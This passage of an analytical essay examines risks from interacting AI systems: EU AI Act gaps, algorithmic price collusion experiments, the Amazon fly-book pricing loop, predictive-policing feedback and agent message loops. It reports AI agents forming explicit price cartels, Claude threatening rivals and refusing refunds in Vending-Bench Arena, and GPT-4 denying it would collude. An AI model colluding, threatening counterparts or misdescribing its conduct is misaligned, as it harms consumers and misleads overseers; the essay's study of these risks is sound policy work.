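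*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, argues that providers cannot test a system with every other system it might interact with, but will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as multi-agent deployments become normal. The brief recommends testing kinds of situation instead, such as competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and contact with systems that have different goals. This is a sensible way to avoid testing every combination, but it would help the benefits office only if someone thought to include applicants' agents that learn from refusals.

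Article 15 explicitly covers feedback loops. Providers of systems that keep learning after launch must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. The rule doesn't apply to the eligibility agent, because that agent doesn't learn. The fraud detector learns from refusals that its own flags helped cause, and its provider would have to address this if the detector is high-risk. This is probably the Act's most useful provision for the example, because it could require the fraud agency's supplier to break the part of the loop that runs between the two agencies. The applicants' agents also learn, but helping someone write an application is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

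After launch, Article 72(2) requires a provider to monitor how its high-risk system performs and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems. This monitoring produces no evidence until people are already using the system, and each provider carries it out separately. The eligibility agent's provider would see more incoming flags and more refusals, and the fraud agent's provider would see more "confirmed" fraud. Nugteren points out that the Act has no mechanism for combining such findings.

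In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, on which companies build agents. The code gives developers a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. For models whose capabilities could pose systemic risks, the code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to evaluate, and calls for techniques that make "ecosystems" of AI agents safer. Nugteren objects that tests of one model's tendencies cannot detect behaviour that exists only when models interact.

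The objection holds for a model tested alone, but a developer could test one kind of interaction by running several copies of its model together. The benefits example is harder to address because the personal agents converge without colluding, so they could all pass even an excellent test for collusion.

### Linked components as one system

A supplier might try to avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into pieces. Suppose the eligibility agent were three agents: one that extracts figures from payslips, one that checks them against the benefit rules, and one that drafts the decision. The supplier of the first could argue that reading payslips is harmless office work.

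The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 on classifying high-risk systems would rule out this argument. According to Nugteren, they treat components that combine to influence a high-risk decision as one system, and no component can escape classification by itself. This explicitly includes agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June.

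This would fix the problem for the three agents. Their joint behaviour would fall within the system boundary, so a misread payslip that led to a refusal would be a risk of the system being assessed, and nobody could dismiss it as someone else's input. The provider would also have the information and authority to address the risk, since it could run all three agents together and change any of them.

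It is less clear how far the approach extends to the fraud agent. Its flags clearly influence a high-risk decision, and a regulator could argue that the flag and the refusal are two steps in one process. But the two agencies chose their systems separately and neither controls the other's, so it is hard to say who would be the provider of the combined system. Nugteren reads the draft as leaving out agents under separate control, which would exclude the loop between the agencies. The applicants' agents are excluded on any plausible reading, because they serve the applicants' purposes and nobody assembled them into a system.

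Nugteren describes a general version of this problem, in which low-risk agents can influence the steps leading up to a high-risk decision and no provider has to assess their combined effect. One response would be to classify agents as high-risk once they reach a certain level of autonomy. Nugteren thinks this idea deserves serious consideration, but would also take into account whether an agent acts without prompting and how sensitive its tools are. In the benefits example, this remedy would be burdensome because every company that offered applicants a sufficiently autonomous assistant would have to write a risk assessment. Each assessment would describe only one assistant that helps people fill in forms truthfully, not the combined effect of many assistants.

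### Does the Act already cover agents?

Nugteren mainly argues that the Act assumes each provider can assess the risks within its own control, an assumption that fails when agents from different providers interact. The brief supports this with an experiment in which two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when used together, compared with under 3% when used separately. The experiment shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, but it concerned adversaries who deliberately combine models, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens by accident.

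Researchers gave advanced AI systems the records of tasks that groups of agents had failed. The systems identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step where things went wrong 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the records and were unsure about 15–30% of cases. If finding the cause is this hard with complete records, a provider with only its own records has a poor chance of finding it.

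The opposing view is that the existing rules are broad enough. The European Commission's preliminary position is that agents are not a separate category under the Act, but that its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue this in more detail in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They find that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes varying levels of autonomy, possible adaptation after deployment and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. They think lawmakers deliberately left out the word "agent" so that the definition would survive changes in technology.

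This seems right about the legal status of a single agent, and Nugteren does not dispute it. But a definition can cover each agent in the loop without giving anyone the duty to examine the loop as a whole. Because the definition is broad, regulators could address interaction through guidance and technical standards without waiting for a new law, and most of Nugteren's recommendations take that route.

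Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory would list the fraud detector as a connected system, which the FRIA's six items do not do. It would probably still omit the applicants' agents, because they reach the office through the same web form that people use.

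The same paper, which finds that agents fall fully within the Act's definition, concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Part of the difficulty is that the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment. Nugteren makes the related point that this rule suits distinct updates better than continuous learning. If the paper is right, agents that drift in this way cannot lawfully do high-risk work, and enforcing that limit would prevent some dangerous interactions.

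The benefits office's loop would pass this test, however. The eligibility agent does not drift, so a provider checking it for drift would find nothing to report. The fraud detector changes only when the agency retrains it, and the agency can keep a record of that. The applicants' agents may well drift in ways that can't be traced, but they are not high-risk.

### The four questions

Both regimes partly cover the exchange between the two agencies but leave out the applicants' agents. Canada's form would be easy to fix. The Secretariat could ask departments whether clients are likely to use their own automated systems, and add points if the answer is yes. The score of 98 would then rise when applicants began using personal agents, and in a borderline case the extra points could trigger a peer review. The EU's rules would be harder to fix, because a wider system boundary needs a provider who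 can take responsibility for everything inside it.

Canadian publication rules help outsiders compare the two agencies' systems, while under the EU's rules information goes mainly from provider to deployer. Nugteren proposes that providers document how their systems behave under competition and cooperation, and state where they have not tested them with other agents. Such a statement would not predict anything, but it would help the office by identifying a gap in documentation that might otherwise seem complete.

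Neither the AIA nor the FRIA includes a method for predicting joint behaviour. The AIA sorts projects by how much scrutiny they need, so it is unfair to expect a forecast from it, but departments still need one. The tests that Nugteren wants, including trials in which several providers run their systems together, come closer to providing it. They would have shown the loop if the organisers had let the agents learn over many rounds of applications, but a single round would have shown only a few extra flags.

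The Treasury Board's rules bind both Canadian agencies, so the government could order the fraud agency to stop training on unconfirmed refusals. An EU regulator could get the same result through the detector's provider, if the detector is high-risk and Article 15 applies. Neither power would apply to the applicants' agents.

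## Collusion between pricing programs

A program that sets petrol prices would fall outside all the assessments described so far, because it processes no personal data, makes no administrative decisions and is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But pricing programs provide some of the best evidence that AI systems can jointly cause a harm that none causes alone, because economists have studied them in a real market as well as in experiments.

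### The price game

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. Each round, 100 buyers want one unit each and will pay up to 16. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge 16, each sells 50 units at a profit of 6 and earns 300 a round. If one shop cuts its price to 15.90 while the other stays at 16, it gets all 100 buyers and earns 590 that round.

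If the shops met only once, each would have a reason to undercut the other until the price was barely above 10. But they meet every round, and each can see what the other charged. Suppose both follow the rule "charge 16 as long as the other shop does, and otherwise charge 10 for good". Undercutting then earns 590 once and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the weight that a shop gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. Holding the price pays when:

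300 + 300δ + 300δ² + … = 300 / (1 − δ) ≥ 590

This is true when δ is at least 1 − 300/590, or about 0.49. A shop that sets prices daily and cares about tomorrow's profit nearly as much as today's has a δ far above that. Both shops can therefore keep the price at 16 out of self-interest without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

More sellers make collusion harder, because each has a smaller share to protect. The threshold rises to 0.66 with three sellers, 0.75 with four and 0.87 with eight. Slow reactions also make collusion harder. If the other seller takes two rounds to respond, the undercutter earns 590 twice, and the threshold for two sellers rises to 0.70. This is why Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, worry about software that detects a rival's price cut and responds quickly.

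The two shops cause the harm jointly, as the two drivers did. Buyers overpay by 600 in total if both shops charge 16, but they don't overpay if either shop charges 10.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

In the price game, somebody wrote the retaliation rule by hand. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would arrive at such a rule on their own. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run values, one for each price it could charge in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

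new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value available next round)

The learning rate, α, determines how far a single result shifts the estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random to gather information. These random picks become less frequent over time. The main experiment had two sellers and 15 possible prices, and a "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate.

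Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. Across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a badly trained program may never have learned that undercutting is profitable. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and in most cases both returned to the old price after five to seven rounds. This retaliation was milder than the permanent price war in the price game, but it still made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

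They also removed the conditions for retaliation. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit. When δ was 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and much of that could have come from rounding prices to the 15 available values. These tests are convincing evidence that the programs had learned to retaliate and that retaliation kept prices high.

The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Older experiments with people almost never found tacit collusion among four or more sellers, though some newer ones have. The weak point is that the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle at typical settings, which is more than a year and a half at one round a minute.

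### German petrol stations

AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. According to Harrington (2024), petrol is a natural market for outside developers because stations may change their prices several times a day, and many German stations adopted software from a2i Systems. Germany also requires stations to disclose their prices, so a program can track competitors' prices constantly.

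Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how margins changed, meaning the difference between what stations charge and what they pay. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

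Stations that buy the software may differ from those that do not, for instance because they expect a good year. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of encouragement from its headquarters. They assumed that this encouragement affects whether a station buys the software but has little to do with local conditions.

Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, report that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. But only stations with competitors gained. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. (A working paper that Assad had circulated earlier gave 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a pair adopted, so older accounts cite smaller effects.)

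Better demand forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because stations without competitors would then have gained too. Where all the stations adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise, which resembles the retaliation in the experiments. However, the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour and could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same program, and a shared supplier could coordinate its customers deliberately. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any of the firms behaved anticompetitively.

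### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two copies of the model set prices for 300 rounds. Each received up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own results, and could write notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program.

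The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included a reminder that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the other a statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". No sensible reviewer would object to either sentence, but both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The wording about profitability led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. With a unit cost of 1, the wording about sales produced an average price of 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

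To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's notes with a sentence warning against a price war. Its next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence recommending undercutting lowered the price by about as much. The notes do influence prices, but the effect is small, and only 239 of their 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars.

The retaliation was also weaker than in the Q-learning experiments. Even with the wording about profitability, when one seller's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was only about one cent lower. Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Fish and colleagues use it for any prices above the competitive level that learning programs reach without human design. Their evidence is stronger for this broader kind of collusion than for the narrower one.

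In the price game, sellers who care little about the future undercut each other, so the researchers tried to lower prices by telling the models to prefer profit now to profit later. The average price hardly changed. This is not very surprising, because the researchers did not specify how strong the preference should be. A seller with a δ of 0.99 would follow the instruction and still be far above the threshold of 0.49.

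In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the wording about profitability. This much more capable model still set prices well above the competitive level, averaging 1.79, though its profits were further from a monopolist's than GPT-4's had been.

These models could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which the company sometimes gave the sellers a private channel. The three to eight agents had the same wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With the channel, one agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

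The messages are clear evidence of a cartel. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers in a price war also end up charging the same price. Anthropic calls both collusion, but does not name the model or say how many times it ran the game.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic's model Claude also formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending machine businesses. Claude threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds there as well. Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training. A shop that rents such a model cannot know that a change in training has made it more likely to form cartels, but the developer can find out by running copies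 together, as the EU's code of practice might lead it to do.

### Doubts about the experiments

Language models reached high prices within 300 rounds and needed no training in the market. This largely resolves an earlier objection to the Q-learning results. Economists had reasonably doubted that those results would carry over to real shops, because few firms would let a program experiment on their customers for 850,000 rounds.

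Another objection is that the experiments test a program against a copy of itself. Calvano and colleagues accept that coordination may be easier between programs of the same kind. Fish and colleagues paired a seller whose instructions had the wording about profitability with one whose instructions had the wording about sales. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the wording about sales set lower prices and earned more. The firm earning less in such a pair would have a reason to rewrite its instructions, which might gradually bring prices down. Both sellers were still GPT-4, so the experiment provides little evidence about rivals with entirely different software. However, many shops buy their pricing software from the same few suppliers, so competition between copies of the same program may not be so unusual.

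The markets in these experiments are also much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues added complications one at a time. Unpredictable demand reduced the profit gain from 85% to between 70% and 80%. A competitor that entered and left at random reduced the gain to below 60% and often made undercutting profitable. Real markets have many such complications at once, so the experimental figures are not reliable forecasts.

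Field evidence is scarce because firms rarely reveal what software they use. The German study is the strongest evidence against the sceptics, but it covers one product in one country. Fish and colleagues also cite 2026 research that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster growth could come from collusion or from better pricing.

Pricing software may also help buyers. Its proponents cite some evidence that it lets rents fall faster in a downturn (Fisher, 2025). In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand. An assessor therefore has to test whether a pricing program is harmful rather than assume that it is.

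### A fixed rival and a copy

The obvious test is to run the program against a rival whose price stays the same. In the price game, a learning program would soon learn that it can undercut this rival and earn 590 every round, because the rival never retaliates.

| Rival in the test | Most profitable response | What the assessor would record |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges 16 | Charge 15.90 | The program undercuts its competitors |
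| Always charges 12 | Charge 11.90 | The program undercuts its competitors |
| A copy that also learns | Charge 16, if the copy retaliates | Prices stay far above cost |

Testing a pricing program against a fixed rival is misleading because it makes the program appear to compete aggressively. Replaying last year's prices has the same flaw, since recorded prices cannot react either. None of these studies ran exactly this comparison, but their results for programs without memory suggest the same conclusion. When sellers could not retaliate, prices fell to roughly the competitive level.

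Testing the program alone does not reveal collusion either. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the best of five models at setting prices as a monopolist, and it found a nearly ideal price within 100 rounds in all three runs. An assessor would have recorded that as competence. Asking the model also does not help, since GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

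To test a pricing program against a copy of itself, an assessor would run the two until their prices settled, compare the result with the competitive price, and then force one program to cut its price to see how the other responded. The forced cut helps the assessor distinguish retaliation from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues needed only a few seconds of computing time to train each pair, so computing time is a poor reason to skip the test, at least for simple programs.

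The test can still mislead if the real competitor uses a different program. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with ones they had not trained against, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. The gain then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the time they had originally taken. A short trial against a new partner could therefore clear a program that would later collude with that partner.

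### What one station would have recorded

Suppose one of two petrol stations in a German town had bought pricing software in 2017 and written an impact assessment, though no law required it. The system description would have listed the software's purpose, supplier and inputs, including the other station's published prices. The risks would probably have included a wrong price on the sign and a software failure. In the section on competition, the assessor might truthfully have said that the program sets prices on its own and exchanges no messages with the competitor.

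Margins did not rise where only one of the two stations had adopted pricing software, but they rose by almost 40% where both had. A trial by the first station to adopt would therefore have supported its assessment. If the other station bought software a few months later, its assessor could have written the same assessment.

The system boundary included the competitor only as a source of data and left out the program that would soon react to the station's own prices. As with the benefits office, one more question on the form would have fixed the scope: which automated systems will react to this one, and how fast?

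The answer would have been harder to find, because the station could see its competitor's prices but not how the competitor chose them. Public agencies can address this problem by sharing information, but doing so is legally risky for competitors. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that warns clients not to reveal anything publicly about their pricing tools, because a regulator might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. The software supplier at least knows which of its customers are neighbours. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol pricing software, which would also show where neighbouring stations use the same program.

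This kind of behaviour was predictable. Economists had worked out the theory of tacit collusion decades earlier, and a supplier could have run two copies of its program against each other in 2017. Such a test could have shown that prices might rise, but not that margins would rise by 40%.

The station also had more power over the outcome than the benefits office has over its loop. Since margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, either station could probably have ended the effect by switching its own off. Neither had a reason to, because both profited from the higher prices drivers paid, and software suppliers were advertising gains of about the size the study later found. An impact assessment depends on an organisation's willingness to act on what it learns, and a station that learned of this effect would have welcomed it.

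### Competition law

This conflict of interest is the best argument for leaving pricing programs to competition law. A competition authority is responsible for the whole market and has power over every seller in it. Calvano and colleagues point out that it can demand the programs and test them in a simulation of the industry, which it cannot do with human managers.

Neves and Bussmann, of Brazil's competition authority, ran a simple simulation in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* of two language-model sellers in a market where the competitive price was 6 and the cartel price 8. Prices settled above the competitive level although nobody had told the models to collude. The results depended partly on whether the prompts were in English or Portuguese, so an authority would have to test a program under the conditions in which firms use it.

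Competition law mainly prohibits agreements rather than high prices. Ghaemi notes in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that enforcement traditionally depends on proof that people intended to agree. The messages in Anthropic's game would at least look like an agreement, even if it was unclear who had made it. Sellers that only read each other's public prices leave no such messages. When Clark and Ershov reviewed the law in June 2023, a firm that adopted pricing software on its own initiative was not breaking competition law in most countries.

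This leniency exists because it is hard to prove that collusion caused a high price and hard to design a remedy. A court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore what its competitors charge. Regulators also believed that people rarely managed to collude without talking, but the experiments suggest this may not hold for programs.

Existing law is easier to apply when competitors share a supplier that pools their data, because the supplier may be coordinating them. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits in the United States against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. The plaintiffs claimed that the company had let landlords coordinate on higher rents.

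For other cases, some economists propose that authorities prohibit particular pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. This would work well for the rule in the price game, which anyone can read in the code. A language model's code contains no such rule, and the sentence that led GPT-4 to set higher prices was an innocent remark about profitability, so an authority would have to judge the model by how it behaves in tests.

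Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, the law could make firms prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. It also raised the possibility of holding outside software developers liable. Either change would give suppliers a strong reason to test their programs against copies of themselves before selling them.

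Firms already have some reason to test their pricing programs against copies. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, an official in charge of criminal enforcement at the US Department of Justice, said that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. A documented test would be a good way to show that understanding. But if the test showed prices rising and the company used the program anyway, the same document would be evidence that it knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

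## A feedback loop between two booksellers' pricing programs

In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a book so high that neither seller could hope to sell it. Unlike collusion, this brought the sellers no profit. Anyone who had seen both programs' rules could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how a researcher in his laboratory wanted an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of recent customer ratings each. Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later,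 bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

The prices Eisen published confirm both multipliers. With the cheaper copy at $1,730,045.91, the more expensive one should have cost $2,198,177, rising to $3,536,674 after two rounds and $23,698,690 after ten. Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the next day and a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if its better ratings attracted an order, so it had to charge well above profnath's price. Sellers could set up such rules easily. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that third-party software could keep a seller's price, for example, $1 below a rival's.

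On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Somebody had evidently noticed, but the price soon began climbing again. Four days later it was $237.19, according to Kent Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The old multipliers would not have produced exactly that price, so one seller may have adjusted a setting without fixing the problem.

### The multiplier condition

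Let m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> be the two sellers' multipliers and p<sub>0</sub> the starting price. After k full rounds the price is:

p<sub>k</sub> = p<sub>0</sub> × (m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub>)<sup>k</sup>

Here the product is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so each round raises the price by about 27%. A $100 book costs about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $11,600 after 20 and $23.4 million after 52. At one round a day, 52 rounds take less than eight weeks.

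The same calculation works for any number of programs that each multiply the previous one's price. The price grows without limit if the product of all the multipliers is above 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Because profnath undercut by only 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have started the climb, and the 27% markup made it fast. If profnath had instead set its price $1 below bordeebook's, the price would still have climbed from any starting point above about $4.70.

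Neither seller could calculate the product of the two multipliers, because each knew only its own. Testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would not have revealed the problem. With the rival at $100, profnath's program would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook's $127.06, and neither price would have changed after that. Testing each program against a copy of itself, which can expose collusion, would also have revealed the problem here. Two copies of bordeebook's program raise the price by 61% a round. Two copies of profnath's lower it by about 0.3% a round, and the rule doesn't prevent it from falling below what the seller paid for the book.

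The booksellers could have learned or guessed much of what they didn't know. Eisen worked out both rules from a public web page in about a week, so either seller could have done the same once the programs were running. Before launch, bordeebook could have asked which rivals would make its rule safe. With a multiplier of 1.270589, the price keeps growing unless the rival charges no more than 78.7% of bordeebook's price. A rival is much more likely to undercut by a few cents, so a sensible guess about the rival would have been enough to foresee the problem.

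Each seller also had the authority to stop the loop. Eisen remarks that the programs had no built-in "sanity check" on prices. A $200 maximum set by profnath would have stopped bordeebook's price at $254.12, and the same maximum set by bordeebook would have stopped profnath's at $199.66. Either cap would have protected both sellers, and neither seller needed to know anything about the other to set one. The harm was slight, since buyers could still get a used copy for $35.54, but a cap is easy to add and works even against loops that nobody has thought of.

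### Patrols that produce crime records

The booksellers' programs reacted directly to each other. A loop can also run through the world, when people act on a program's predictions and the results become its next data. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities were using, predicted where to send patrols from past crime records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled such a program as an urn containing red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day has three steps:

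1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. Its colour decides which area the only officer patrols.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Nothing goes in for the other area, however much crime happens there.

If the two crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols doesn't show it, because the split depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

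"Eventually" can be a very long time. If the urn keeps every record and starts with 100 for each area, it would typically need trillions more before area B got 90% of the patrols. The loop runs much faster in a program that discards old records, and Ensign and colleagues trained PredPol on only the previous 180 days. In an extreme version, each month's patrols follow the previous month's records alone. The ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by 10% a month, just as the book's price grew by 27% a round:

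| Months | Share of patrols in B | Share with the correction described below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| 24 | 90.8% | 52.4% |
| 48 | 99.0% | 52.4% |

Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which is 52.4% for B. The loop reaches that share after one month and then exceeds it.

One correction is to discard a share of each area's crime records equal to its share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police drop 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the police make 1,000 visits. The 900 visits to A produce 90 records, and the 100 visits to B produce 10. After the discards, each area has 9 records, which matches their equal crime rates. The police could do this without access to the supplier's program, because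 the correction only filters the program's input.

Ensign and colleagues also used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier simulation. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share in the urn model moved towards 100%, but with the correction it settled near the right level. PredPol's shares fluctuated wildly between simulated runs, and with the correction they fluctuated around the right value.

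These runs counted only crimes that officers discovered. Residents also report crimes regardless of where police patrol, which weakens the loop considerably. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, which is too high but well below 100%. However, the formula assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that they do not, and accept that their correction might then fail.

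An ordinary accuracy test could miss the loop, because the predictions help make themselves true. If areas A and B have equal crime but A gets 90% of the patrols, about 90% of recorded crime comes from A, and a program that predicted this would look very accurate. Hiring and parole have a similar problem, because employers learn only how well the people they hire work, and the authorities learn only whether the prisoners they release reoffend.

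A police force that assessed only its program would have set the scope too narrowly, listing crime records as the input and patrol plans as the output but leaving out the officers whose patrols produce new records. But the force had the information it needed, because it planned the patrols and kept the records. A simple simulation would have shown the drift, and the force could have filtered its own records without anyone else's permission.

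The same filter would not fix the benefits office's feedback loop. In the urn model, officers record real crimes but record too many from one place. The fraud agency trains its detector on refusals, some of which were of truthful applicants, and discarding some of the refusals would leave the rest just as misleading.

### Loops between AI agents

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers, and let twenty researchers try to make them fail. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Without being asked, they also designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux scheduled a task to check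 for Ash's messages indefinitely.

Either agent alone would have answered one message and stopped. Together, each message led to one reply, a multiplier of 1, so the exchange continued without growing. If three agents had each answered every message from the other two, the number of new messages would have doubled each round and reached 1,024 after ten rounds.

The loop cost little to run, and the researchers set it up on purpose, so it is weak evidence of how often agents get stuck by accident. They had tried to reproduce an earlier incident in which an owner panicked and shut Flux down. That incident turned out not to be a loop, because a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

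Loops can also run from one model to the next through training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The scoring system for that personality favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. Some of the models' answers then became training examples, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI did not separate this effect from the original scoring error, so it is uncertain how much the loop contributed. Like the police, OpenAI had access to every part of the loop, but it found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training.

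### Drawing the loop before launch

An assessor can look for loops by drawing an arrow from each output of a system to whoever or whatever reacts to it, then following the arrows to see whether any lead back. Hazard analysts have formal methods for this, but a diagram of the booksellers' loop needs only two boxes, and the police loop needs three. The assessor then asks whether a small increase in an output comes back larger, and whether anything limits the growth.

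Software can do part of this work. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that searches agents' code for loops with no limit on retries, time or tokens. It flagged 74 potential cases, which two of the researchers then checked by hand. In one confirmed case, a program kept requesting plans from a language model until it got an acceptable one, however long that took. Most of the loops could run up large bills or tie up the model. Such a scanner cannot follow a loop into another organisation's code, but it can find a missing limit in one organisation's own code, which would have been enough for either bookseller.

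The benefits office's loop has a multiplier too. Suppose every 100 extra wrongful refusals in the fraud agency's training data lead its detector to flag 300 more truthful applications, and the office refuses half of them. That produces 150 new wrongful refusals, a multiplier of 1.5, so the problem grows with each round of training. If the office refused fewer than a third of the flagged applications, the multiplier would fall below 1 and the problem would shrink. The office can choose its refusal rate, but only the fraud agency can train the detector with and without the extra refusals to measure how many flags each one causes.

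## Cascading failure in the 2010 Flash Crash and in chains of AI agents

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, thousands of traders and trading programs reacted to one another in the US stock market. Share prices fell by 5–6% in less than five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. No single firm could have stopped the fall, whereas a cap on either of the two programs that drove up the price of the fly book would have stopped the climb. Chains of AI agents can fail in a similar way, but one organisation often runs the whole chain and can therefore test it.

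### 6 May 2010

The main official account is a joint report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They released it on 30 September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as protection, because if the market falls, the profit on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares.

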